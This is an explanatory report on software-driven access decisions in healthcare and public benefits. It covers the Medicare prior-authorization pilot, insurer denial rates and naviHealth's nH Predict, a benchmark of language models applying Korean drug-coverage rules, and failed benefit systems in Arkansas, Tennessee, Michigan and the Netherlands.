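# Automated Access Decisions in Healthcare and Public Services: Wrongful Denials, Human Review, Appeals and Accountability

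## What an automated access decision is

An access decision grants or refuses a person a service, payment, benefit or account. Health insurers make access decisions when they agree or decline to pay for treatment, public agencies make them when someone applies for food aid or unemployment pay, and identity services make them when someone tries to open an account. The insurer, agency or company that makes the decision is the operator. Many operators use software to make or recommend these decisions, or to choose which cases go to which staff. This use of software is automated gatekeeping. A company that builds or runs the software for an operator is a vendor.

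In a routine case, a 70-year-old woman in Ohio has back pain that runs down one leg. Her doctor proposes an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal nerves, and wants to confirm beforehand that her insurance will pay. The process from that question to a final answer has six steps: request, evidence, criteria, decision, notice and review.

### One spinal injection, six steps

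The woman has traditional Medicare, the US government's own health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since January 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has used technology companies to check requests for these injections and about a dozen other procedures in six states, including Ohio. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) describes the review process.

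The doctor's office sends the company a short request with the patient's name and Medicare number, the diagnosis and procedure codes, and the place of treatment. If the Medicare number is missing or invalid, the company dismisses the request without considering medical need. The doctor may also give the injection without sending a request and then bill for it. Medicare's payment contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to supply them.

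Under the March 2026 version of the guide, the file must contain a pain or function score from before treatment, along with an examination and imaging that point to a recognized cause, such as a herniated disc. It must also show that the pain has lasted at least four weeks and that gentler care did not relieve it or the patient could not tolerate that care. Acute shingles pain is exempt from the four-week wait. The doctor must document the planned spinal level, the imaging that will guide the needle, the patient's exercise or rehabilitation program, and the absence of infection and other contraindications. CMS has since changed the documentation rules for these injections, according to *Peripheral Nerve Coverage Policies*, a notice from the American College of Radiology to its members.

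The criteria are the tests that the company applies to that file. They come from Medicare's existing national and regional coverage policies, which the pilot does not change. Some are simple counts, such as the limit of four injection sessions per patient for each region of the spine in any 12 months. Others require judgment, such as whether the pain is "severe enough to greatly impact quality of life or function".

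The company should reach its decision within three calendar days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. An approval is provisional and lasts 120 days. CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review a refusal before the company issues it, but does not require this for approvals.

The notice then goes to the doctor's office, with a copy to the patient. CMS has written the reasons for refusal in advance. Its *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) lists eleven for epidural steroid injections, eight of which begin with "Insufficient documentation". A refusal for one of these eight reasons does not establish whether the patient meets the criteria. She may never have tried physical therapy, or the note about it may be in another clinic's files. Refusals for a missing document or a missed interview or deadline, rather than for failing to meet the criteria,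 are procedural denials. They matter even more in public benefits than in medicine.

The last step is review. The doctor can correct the file and resubmit it any number of times, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. A formal appeal is harder to get because it requires a denied bill, and the doctor can submit a bill only after giving the injection. Someone who wants to appeal must therefore go ahead without approval, submit a bill that the contractor will deny because of the refusal on file, and contest that denial.

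Other access decisions follow the same steps, but the evidence, criteria and notices differ. An applicant for food aid sends payslips instead of scans. In an online identity check, the evidence is a photograph, the criterion is a minimum similarity to the passport picture, and the notice may be only an error message.

### The insurance terms

The check on the Ohio injection is a prior authorization, an approval that an insurer requires before a treatment. Insurers also review care while a patient is receiving it, for example during a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, and afterwards, when the bill arrives. A review of whether care is medically necessary, at any of these stages, is usually called utilization review. State and federal definitions of the term differ, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organization.

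In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care itself. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans to provide Medicare benefits, and these plans routinely require prior authorization. Traditional Medicare had required it only for a short list of services, including certain hospital outpatient procedures and recurring ambulance rides (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). That is why the six-state pilot drew so much attention. The states run Medicaid, a separate program for people with low incomes, under CMS's oversight, often through private plans.

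### What the software does

Software can have three degrees of control over a case. Routing software sorts cases, sending some to a fast queue and others to a nurse or a fraud investigator. Recommending software proposes an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Deciding software issues the answer without a person approving it first.

The same system can have different degrees of control over approvals and denials. An insurer quoted in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* described a model that either approves a prior authorization request or routes it to a human reviewer, who makes any denial. (NAIC, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, is the body of US state insurance regulators.) The model still determines which requests are scrutinized. Software that recommends decisions carries a separate risk of automation bias, people's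 tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. One insurer told NAIC that it monitors the timing of staff decisions for signs of this.

NAIC asked insurers what share of their algorithms run with no human intervention, what share suggest an answer to a person, and what share only supply information. Of 84 insurers, 54 put the fully automated share at zero, another 27 put it at 5% or less, and two put it at 75%. These answers are hard to interpret because they cover everything from marketing to fraud detection and count algorithms regardless of how many cases each one handles. One respondent called the question very poorly worded and asked whether NAIC wanted a count "of decisions or by impact of decisions".

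The software also differs in how it produces an output. The oldest method is fixed rules. For example, a programmer writes a rule that a patient who has had four injection sessions in the past 12 months does not qualify for a fifth, and the program checks each request against it. KFF notes that insurers have long used decision trees of this sort to generate approvals. A wrong result comes from a bad rule or a bad entry, such as a session that a clinic recorded twice, and someone with access to both the rules and the entries can find the error.

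In statistical prediction, a vendor trains a model on a large set of past requests and their outcomes, and the model estimates how a new request would have fared or how many days of care a patient will need. It produces a probability or another number without following a written rule. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), which summarizes work by the health law scholar Michelle Mello and colleagues, describes two resulting problems. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions also learns their flaws. A model also cannot account for facts missing from its data. For example, tools that estimate when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have information about who is at home to help. The choice of what to predict also matters. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare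 needs and greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read documents. Several insurers told NAIC that they use or are studying tools that extract facts from scanned records, check whether a file is complete or summarize a doctor's notes. A language model can overlook a sentence or invent one, and a fixed rule that relies on the error will then give a wrong answer. Doctors and patients also use language models to prepare requests and draft appeals. All three kinds of software could process the Ohio request in one afternoon: a language model finds the earlier injections in the notes, a rule compares their number with the limit, and a predictive score determines which queue the file goes into.

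### Two errors and who bears them

An access decision can be wrong in two ways.

| | The person meets the criteria | The person does not meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator grants** | Correct approval | Wrongful approval: the operator pays, and taxpayers or other policyholders share the cost; a patient may undergo a useless procedure |
| **The operator refuses** | Wrongful denial: the person goes without or pays privately; the doctor or family spends time contesting it | Correct denial |

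Making approval harder reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful denials. For example, if a program scores each request from 0 to 100, raising the approval threshold from 60 to 80 rejects more requests that should be denied, but also more that should be approved. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or a better program. An operator that pays for wrongful approvals but pays little or nothing for wrongful denials has a financial reason to set a high threshold.

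The table does not account for flaws in the criteria themselves. A denial can be correct under the policy but medically wrong if the policy is out of date. People also often disagree about which box a case belongs in, so measuring how many cases fall in each box requires an independent check of the files.

A wrongful denial is also harder to notice than most software errors, because to an operator it looks exactly like a correct one. In both, the case is closed and no money is paid. By contrast, if a payroll program underpays a whole department, the employer soon hears of it and can correct it. A person who is wrongly denied has to prove the error to the organization that refused them, often with records that somebody else holds, and many never try. Mello and colleagues, in Stanford Health Policy's account, write that many denials that should be reversed never are, in part because confusing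 letters discourage appeals.

Delay itself causes harm, since a later reversal cannot undo months of pain or an eviction. Medicare patients in Washington, another of the pilot states, struggled for months with delays and denials, according to The Seattle Times' *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026). In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, which the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarizes, 93% of the doctors who answered reported delayed care and 94% reported poor clinical outcomes for patients. These are percentages of doctors, who have their own complaints about the paperwork, so they don't show what share of patients were harmed.

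### How widely health insurers use it

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 84% of health insurers use AI or machine learning. It comes from the NAIC survey, in which 78 of 93 companies said they did. Sixteen states sent out the survey in October 2024, with answers due by January 2025. The uses included sales, data processing, fraud detection, disease management and utilization review, so the 84% does not measure how many insurers let software refuse care.

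The answers on prior authorization come closer to that. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, broke them down by market in a memo to fellow regulators (Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). The last two columns count every insurer that was using, planning to use, or exploring AI for the purpose.

| Market | Insurers in the market | AI to approve prior authorizations | AI to deny them |
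|---|---|---|---|
| Individual policies | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employers | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Larger employers | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Students | 18 | 14 | 2 |

In the individual market, only 29 insurers had an approval tool in regular use, and only four had a denial tool. NAIC's executive summary reports that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations, but that figure is based on the nine companies in the table, five of which were still at the research stage.

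The survey has several limitations. Its answers are nearly two years old. NAIC left out scorecards that apply fixed rules, so an insurer that used only these to deny claims could truthfully report no AI. It also counted some ordinary regression models as machine learning, which raises the total. It did not ask about Medicare Advantage or about health plans that employers fund themselves, which according to KFF cover most workers with insurance through their job. Some counts are inconsistent, since a summary table shows 18 companies with AI for prior authorization in production, but 29 reported it for individual policies alone.

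### The case for automation

The simplest argument for automation is speed. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. If software approves the clearly acceptable requests immediately, those patients stop waiting and human reviewers have more time for difficult cases. Mello and colleagues add that software could help a doctor's office catch a missing document before it sends a request, which would prevent many refusals for "insufficient documentation".

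Automation can also make decisions more consistent, since two reviewers can read the same file differently, while a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same facts. Human review is a weak standard anyway, as Mello and colleagues find that both human reviewers and older algorithms make frequent errors. But a consistent program also repeats its mistakes in every case that fits the pattern. Insurers say that AI benefits their customers, but Mello observes that they have not published the data that would confirm it.

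Federal health officials say that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients in the pilot called it "horrendous", according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. The review noted findings that prior authorization can cut costs without lowering the quality of care, as well as evidence that it can delay or deny necessary treatment.

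An insurer can make approvals faster and more consistent without using software to deny care, but it saves on treatment only when it refuses some care or doctors stop requesting it. Early results from the Medicare pilot are consistent with this. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found significant declines in the services under review, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the study, reporting that over the first six months epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. Levin-Scherz, a physician, considers the targeted procedures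 low-value care but allows that some patients might benefit from them. The study counted procedures, so it does not show which of the forgone injections would have helped patients.

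## How health insurers' systems turn a request into a denial

In the NAIC survey, many more insurers had AI tools for approving prior authorizations than for denying them. Insurers generally say that a doctor makes any final denial on medical grounds, but software can strongly influence the outcome before the doctor opens the file. It may flag a missing document or a mismatch between the patient's record and the coverage criteria, or predict when the patient should no longer need care.

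Much of the public evidence on how these systems work comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. They concentrated on post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay. This includes short-term nursing and therapy in skilled nursing facilities, more intensive therapy in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, and extended treatment for critically ill patients in long-term acute care hospitals.

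An insurer saves a lot when a patient goes home instead of to a facility. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The Senate staff calculated that thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,900 in 2022.

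### A document is missing

A completeness check compares a request with a list of required items. Each item is either there or not, so the check needs no medical judgment. If an item is missing, the insurer can send the request back, ask for the item, or deny the request for insufficient documentation.

Some doctors' offices run a similar check before they submit anything. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues, 2026) describes one for bills. It looks for a procedure code, a charge above zero, at least one unit of service, a drug code, and a service date earlier than the date of the claim. If any of these is missing or wrong, the program returns the claim to the office, which can fix it at little cost. If the problem is found only after submission, the insurer may deny the claim.

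The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought in 2020, manages post-acute care for several insurers. Hospitals and doctors send it the patient's details through an online portal or answer its questions by phone. In April 2022, naviHealth told the staff who took these calls not to guide callers or give them answers, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The stated aim was to admit the appropriate patients to the appropriate level of care. The instruction is reasonable in that coaching could lead callers to tailor their answers to get approval, but it also means that callers who misunderstand a question and leave out a decisive fact get no help.

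A good checklist can also prevent denials. At a meeting about the high number of successful appeals, a naviHealth employee explained that the company's own portal used a checklist, which made follow-up questions much less likely. In January 2023, about 15% of naviHealth's requests still arrived through UnitedHealthcare's general portal instead.

### The record does not match the criteria

Once the file is complete, the insurer compares it with the coverage policy. Fixed rules can automate this comparison by testing conditions joined by "and" and "or". In *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) call this rule-based approach time-tested but say it has known limitations.

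Criteria that require judgment are difficult to automate. Humana's criteria for long-term hospitals, for example, included whether an illness was "complex enough" to need further hospital care. Someone has to turn that into a yes or a no before a rule can be applied.

UnitedHealthcare considered two tools for this stage in 2021. The first, its Auto Authorization Model, approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. The factors it used included how often the insurer already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much an automatic approval would save in staff costs. None of these factors describes the patient's condition. The second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed reviewers to relevant evidence in the file. In internal tests, it cut six to ten minutes from each review.

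In early tests, the Auto Authorization Model sped up handling and increased denials. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials came from evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians still made the denials, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If the overlooked evidence was sound, the tool corrected wrongful approvals. But a process better at finding reasons to refuse than to approve would also increase denials.

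### A forecast becomes a limit

naviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need. Its inputs are the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, according to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that The Hospitalist summarizes. The program compares the patient with a database of six million others and estimates a length of stay and a target discharge date.

Such an estimate describes what happened to similar people, but Medicare's criteria concern what this patient still needs. Two patients of the same age with the same diagnosis may recover at very different speeds. The estimate becomes a limit if staff treat the predicted date as the date payment should stop.

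A naviHealth document projected that a patient who entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, describe what appears to be the same case and name the patient as Walter. Two days before the denial, a doctor who was a medical director at naviHealth cited the 16.6-day estimate as part of the case for ending payment, asserting that she had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria.

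STAT also reported that naviHealth pressed its staff to keep to the forecasts. In 2022 the company told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a 16.6-day forecast, 3% is about half a day and 1% is about four hours. *Denied by AI*, STAT's prize entry published by the Online Journalism Awards, calls the 1% figure an overall target, so it may have applied to a manager's patients taken together, leaving some room for individual exceptions.

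The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the program helps patients and facilities plan for discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on CMS criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The program's role in admissions is also disputed. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict to determine the best placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the notes were wrong if they implied that the program made admission decisions. Even if the program did not formally make them, a target with a penalty attached would still give staff a strong reason to follow its forecast.

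### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

The three insurers gave the Senate staff their denial rates for initial decisions on Medicare Advantage requests, before any appeal. The insurers had never had to publish these rates.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing facility, 2019 → 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 → 2022 | Long-term hospital, 2019 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
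| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% over these years. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because post-acute requests are a small share of the total. Regulators who saw only the overall rate would have missed the increase in post-acute denials.

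The figures do not show that software caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 4.1% in 2020, before naviHealth took over this work in 2021. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet its nursing-facility rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. Humana's denials for long-term hospitals rose between 2020 and 2022, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations linked that rise to training sessions that stressed the cost of such care. The subcommittee had no documents showing that predictive software caused it.

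In June 2024, UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 71% of those for long-term hospitals, according to MedCity News (2026). Both rates were lower than in 2022. CVS's rates had risen to 51% and 80%, and Humana's to 54% and 72%. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was almost unchanged at 12.9%, according to a July letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). These figures cover a single month, so small differences from the annual rates may mean little.

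The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), the source of the June 2024 figures, also compared naviHealth with others that process nursing-facility requests. naviHealth handled half of all such requests and denied 14%, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or providers appealed, which is why HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises concerns about the initial decisions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth also supplies staff and procedures and may handle different patients.

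### What language models add

A language model can extract facts from a doctor's notes, compare them with the insurer's written policy and draft an explanation. This lets an insurer automate checks that would once have required a programmer to encode every policy.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI-written summary may give the human reviewer a preconceived answer. Bias can also come from the text used to train the model. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites an earlier study in which language models recommended invasive treatment more often for patients who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless.

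*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how well models apply coverage criteria. In South Korea, a public agency checks hospitals' claims against national rules after treatment. The researchers used these rules to write three fictional cases for each of 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, or 222 cases in total. In the first case, the patient meets every condition, and in the second, the patient clearly fails at least one. The third leaves out a fact that the rules require, so the record isn't enough to determine whether the patient is eligible.

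One case involves the drug topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer. The patient is eligible if the record shows that this is the second line of treatment and ineligible if it is the first. If the record does not give the line of treatment, the correct answer is "undeterminable". Three cancer clinicians and a utilization review nurse checked the cases. They initially agreed on 211 of the 222 and settled the others by discussion.

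Each model received the official guideline and definitions of the three possible answers. The researchers ran every case three times and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models correctly classified 93.2% to 98.6% of the eligible cases and 86.5% to 97.3% of the ineligible ones, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of the cases that could not be decided from the record.

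| Model | Undeterminable cases answered correctly (of 74) | Wrongly called eligible | Wrongly called ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 37 | 4 |

Most errors occurred when a model filled in a missing fact. The models often overlooked section headings that limited a drug to a particular purpose, such as maintenance treatment. Most models also missed footnotes that restricted certain drugs to approved hospitals. The uterine cancer rules, some of which had 11 conditions, caused the most errors. Across the six models, only 16.7% of answers to the unsettled cases under these rules were correct. Telling the models to check each condition in turn did not significantly improve the results, and neither did giving them web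 search, which they almost never used.

When a case is unsettled because a fact is missing, the safe response is to ask for that fact. If an insurer's system treats the missing fact as a failed condition, it can wrongly deny a patient who meets every condition. The models rarely made this mistake. They called unsettled cases ineligible in 8 of 444 answers and eligible in 188.

That second error can also lead to a denial, but later. In South Korea, the hospital may give the drug and then lose the payment when the agency reviews the claim. Each treatment cycle typically costs about $2,200 to $4,400. In the United States, a doctor's office that relied on such an answer might send an incomplete request, which the insurer could refuse.

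The benchmark tested models available in early 2026, on default settings and without tools for repeatedly checking their work, so newer or better-equipped systems may do better. The task could be harder with real medical records, because the fictional cases presented the facts in neat fields. Seo and colleagues did not test people on the same cases, so the results do not show whether a human reviewer would make fewer mistakes.

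### Learning from past denials and past spending

A developer needs past cases with known outcomes to train a predictive model. The insurer's own decisions are the easiest outcomes to obtain, but they don't show whether a request should have been approved. Suppose an insurer wrongly denied 30 of 100 similar requests and approved the rest. A model trained on those decisions will estimate roughly a 30% chance of denial for the next such request. Testing the model on other past decisions will not expose the problem, because they contain the same errors and the model scores best when it repeats them.

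CVS built a model to predict which inpatient requests it would approve. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on requests from the following months, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. CVS counted the model's approval of a request as a "mistake" whenever its staff thought the request should be denied, even if the staff were wrong.

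The company tried two settings. The one meant to maximize savings had a mistake rate of 1.5% and a projected net saving of about $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests. The one meant to maximize automatic approvals had a mistake rate of 2.1% and a net loss of more than $400,000. In the savings setting, the mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% across the Medicare Advantage division. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. The model could approve requests but not deny them, so an error inherited from past denials would send a patient's request to slower human review, where it could still be denied.

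An insurer's errors can also affect which claims doctors' offices submit. Jadoon and colleagues trained a model to warn providers which items on a bill an insurer is likely to refuse. They used 678,881 billed items from one US insurer, which had denied 31.9% of them. On later claims, the model caught 75.6% of the denials, and about two-thirds of its warnings were correct. One risk measure they calculated was the past denial rate for the doctor's specialty. If the insurer had treated a specialty unfairly, the model would flag that specialty's claims as risky. Such warnings are useful to a billing office, but they could also discourage it from submitting valid claims.

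Past spending can distort a model's results in a different way, as the 2019 study of costs and Black patients' needs showed. If two patients are equally sick, but one received $10,000 of treatment and the other received $6,000 because the nearest clinic was full, a model that predicts spending accurately will rank the second patient as less needy. More data of the same kind will not correct this, because the developer chose the wrong thing to predict.

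The length of a nursing home stay has a similar weakness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that it is not "some biological variable", according to another article in the AI Incident Database. Some patients leave because they cannot pay or their insurance is poor, so a forecast based on their stays may underestimate the care similar patients need. If staff shorten new stays to match the forecast and the developer adds those stays to the training data, the forecast will appear correct.

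In late 2022 and early 2023, a UnitedHealthcare working group also discussed using machine learning to identify the cases that patients or doctors were likely to appeal. The group's stated goal was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company might concentrate on those cases rather than on wrongful denials generally. Patients sought reconsideration of less than 10% of denied Medicare Advantage requests in 2022, so a system that corrected only the decisions likely to be appealed could leave many other errors in place.

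### Evidence on faster approvals

In January 2026, *Health Affairs* published the Stanford team's analysis of AI in utilization review. According to Xsolis' *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management*, the analysis discusses 21 tools, of which only three check care during a hospital stay and only two are "collaborative" platforms for insurers and providers. Xsolis sells one of the 21 tools, so it has an interest in how readers see the analysis.

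According to the review, AI could enable automatic approvals and more complete requests. It could also help doctors find the denials most likely to be reversed and draft the appeals, and help insurers explain their decisions in plainer language. Stanford Health Policy adds that easier appeals might discourage insurers from issuing inappropriate denials.

These are mostly expectations rather than measured results. Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence of how well the tools work "remains scarce". UnitedHealthcare's measured saving of six to ten minutes per review is in staff time, and a patient whose request waits three days in a queue may not notice it.

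Internal CVS figures from 2022 are better evidence that automation can approve requests on a large scale. The company automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other specific procedures, but only 11% of those for facility admissions and lengths of stay, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Automation therefore did much less to speed up approvals for the expensive care that insurers deny most often.

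The savings help explain the difference. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. Earlier that year CVS had seen a "significant opportunity" to approve more requests automatically, but it gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

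## How benefit agencies' systems cut people off

A benefit agency can end someone's health coverage or demand back money they have already spent, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment usually stays insured. Agencies also regularly recheck whether current recipients still qualify, so one software error can affect thousands of them.

The software behind five of the best-known failures mostly followed fixed rules. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, and its officials caused much of the harm in ways that didn't involve the model.

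| System | What the software did | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Set each person's weekly hours of help | Fixed scoring formula, which researchers had built from statistics on care |
| TennCare, Tennessee | Rechecked people's eligibility for Medicaid | Fixed rules applied to the state's records |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused people of unemployment fraud | Fixed rules |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Chose which applications staff should check | Model trained on past applications |
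| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts | Division of a year's income into equal parts |

### A formula sets the hours of care

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for aides who help people with disabilities wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used judgment to set the weekly hours. The state then switched to a formula. The nurse still asked a long list of questions, but software used some of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with its own number of hours.

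Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who challenged the formula used to set care hours, told Lecher about an assessor who recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client's foot had been amputated. The lawsuit also exposed programming errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which changed the results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

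The formula was meant to make hours more consistent, because nurses using their own judgment can give similar people very different hours. Brant Fries, who developed the grouping method, defended it as a fair way to divide limited resources. Some people's hours went up, but a nurse who saw that 32 hours were too few could no longer add more.

In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. A trial judge barred the formula in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The judge did not decide how many hours anyone needed.

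Mansi and Riedl (2025) reviewed 31 US lawsuits in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*. The healthcare harms they reported include those in the Arkansas case and in similar suits in Idaho, West Virginia and Oregon. They found that state systems were often stopped sooner than private companies', because the states' decisions violated the rights of vulnerable people. Judges ordered states to stop using the systems at once and return to their previous methods. Mansi and Riedl call all the systems "AI tools", which obscures how simple some of them were.

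### A renewal check misses a disability

People can qualify for Medicaid in several ways, for example through low income, pregnancy or disability. Someone who no longer qualifies in one way may still qualify in another, so a renewal program has to check every way of qualifying before it ends coverage.

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.5 million people. In March 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, which the consulting firm Deloitte operates. The system's automatic renewal process did not consider people's disability status or other facts that would have made them eligible, according to WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops*. Tennessee's Medicaid program excludes most adults who have neither a disability nor a dependent child, so people can lose coverage at renewal if their disability is overlooked.

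Thirty-five children and adults brought a class action, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In August 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had unlawfully ended coverage for thousands of families. He found violations of the Constitution, federal Medicaid law and disability law, and wrote that the state "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that cut off disabled people, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) opens by stating that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them.

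Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, point to faults in the system's notices as well as its eligibility rules, and to obstacles that kept people from getting a hearing. Both work for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case. The court found the state liable but left the two sides to negotiate the remedy.

About 25 states use similar Deloitte systems, according to WPLN's summary of an investigation by Fortune and KFF Health News. An error in shared software could therefore recur in other states, although each state has its own rules and records.

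### A mismatch becomes a fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared people's claims with employers' reports. When the two differed, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in. If a person did not answer, the program could record a finding of fraud.

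Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is not evidence of that intention. The mismatch could be an employer's mistake. Yet the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. The state ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. It agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, after its supreme court allowed victims to seek damages.

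In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an advance toward the cost of childcare and checks the amount later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on applications already marked correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International found in 2021 that staff checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told why those applications had scored high. Most applicants are honest, so even a fairly accurate score will flag many innocent people.

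A flag from the model led to a check, and officials' decisions after the check often ruined families. They read the law as requiring a parent who had made a small mistake to repay the full benefit for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that they had paid a €200 share of the costs might owe the whole €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to all the clients of childcare agencies they suspected. Many investigations of these agencies began without the model, so the affair would have harmed many families even if the tax authority had never used it.

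The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It offered affected parents at least €30,000 each and has recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

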